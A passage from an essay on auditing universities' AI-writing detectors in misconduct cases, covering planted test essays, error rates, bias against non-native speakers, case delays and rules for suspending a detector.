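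A low dismissal rate is ambiguous too. The University of Victoria's ombudsperson found that some decision-makers may start from the belief that a student used AI and look for evidence to support it, according to The Martlet's *Report suggests students being treated unfairly in academic misconduct cases*. Decision-makers who do this will dismiss few cases, and their files may look thorough.

An auditor can avoid this problem by placing essays of known origin among the real flags. Essays written before ChatGPT are suitable if the assignment has hardly changed and reviewers can't tell from the dates that they are old. The auditor should use only old essays that the detector flags, because their prose might mislead a reviewer too. At a false positive rate of 1%, finding 60 would mean running about 6,000 old essays through the detector. If reviewers wrongly referred none of the 60, their true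 error rate could still be as high as about 5%. The audit also needs some essays that staff have secretly generated with AI, because otherwise reviewers who dismissed every flag would get a perfect result. Old essays can test only the decision to refer, as there is no student to interview. To test the viva, a university would need volunteers who had written their essays under supervision.

Curtis and White found a higher share of non-native English speakers among the accused students, which could reflect biased software, suspicious teachers or a real difference in behaviour. A university can partly separate these explanations by running the detector on supervised work from each group and comparing how often reviewers dismiss each group's flags. If reviewers dismiss nine of a group's 30 flags, the dismissal rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, so a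 small university would have to combine several years of data.

The audit should record working time and waiting time separately, because a case may take six months and still get only five minutes of anyone's attention. Averages based on closed cases are misleading when the slowest cases are still open, as nearly 700 were at LSU. The University of Toronto has begun to publish data on cases resolved within three months, after its ombudsperson recommended this. A university should also report how many cases are open and how old the oldest is.

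Readers can tell little about how well a university handles cases from their number alone. UNSW, in Sydney, recorded 530 cases of unauthorised generative AI use in 2024, up from 166 the year before. The increase could reflect more cheating, more detection or more suspicion. If ACU had published its referrals, dismissals and confirmed breaches each year under fixed definitions, there would have been much less to dispute about its 6,000 cases.

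### A rule for switching the tool off

ACU knew about its detector's problems for a year, which is a good reason to agree on a suspension rule in advance. A university might suspend its detector if the software flags more than 1% of essays known to be written by humans, if reviewers refer more than 5% of the planted innocent essays, or if the oldest case has waited longer than eight weeks. The exact numbers matter less than setting them before anyone has a reason to defend the tool.

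The dismissal rate is a poor trigger on its own. In the example, careful reviewers would dismiss about 16% of flags. If the limit were 25%, a college with only 12 flags would still reach it by chance about 29% of the time, and an office that wanted to keep its detector could stay below it by dismissing fewer cases.

If a university suspends the tool, it should also stop any open case that has no other evidence. Affected past findings are harder to identify, because a panel may have relied on a score without mentioning it. A university that kept a record of who saw the score, and when, could identify students whose panels may have relied on it and offer them a fresh review.
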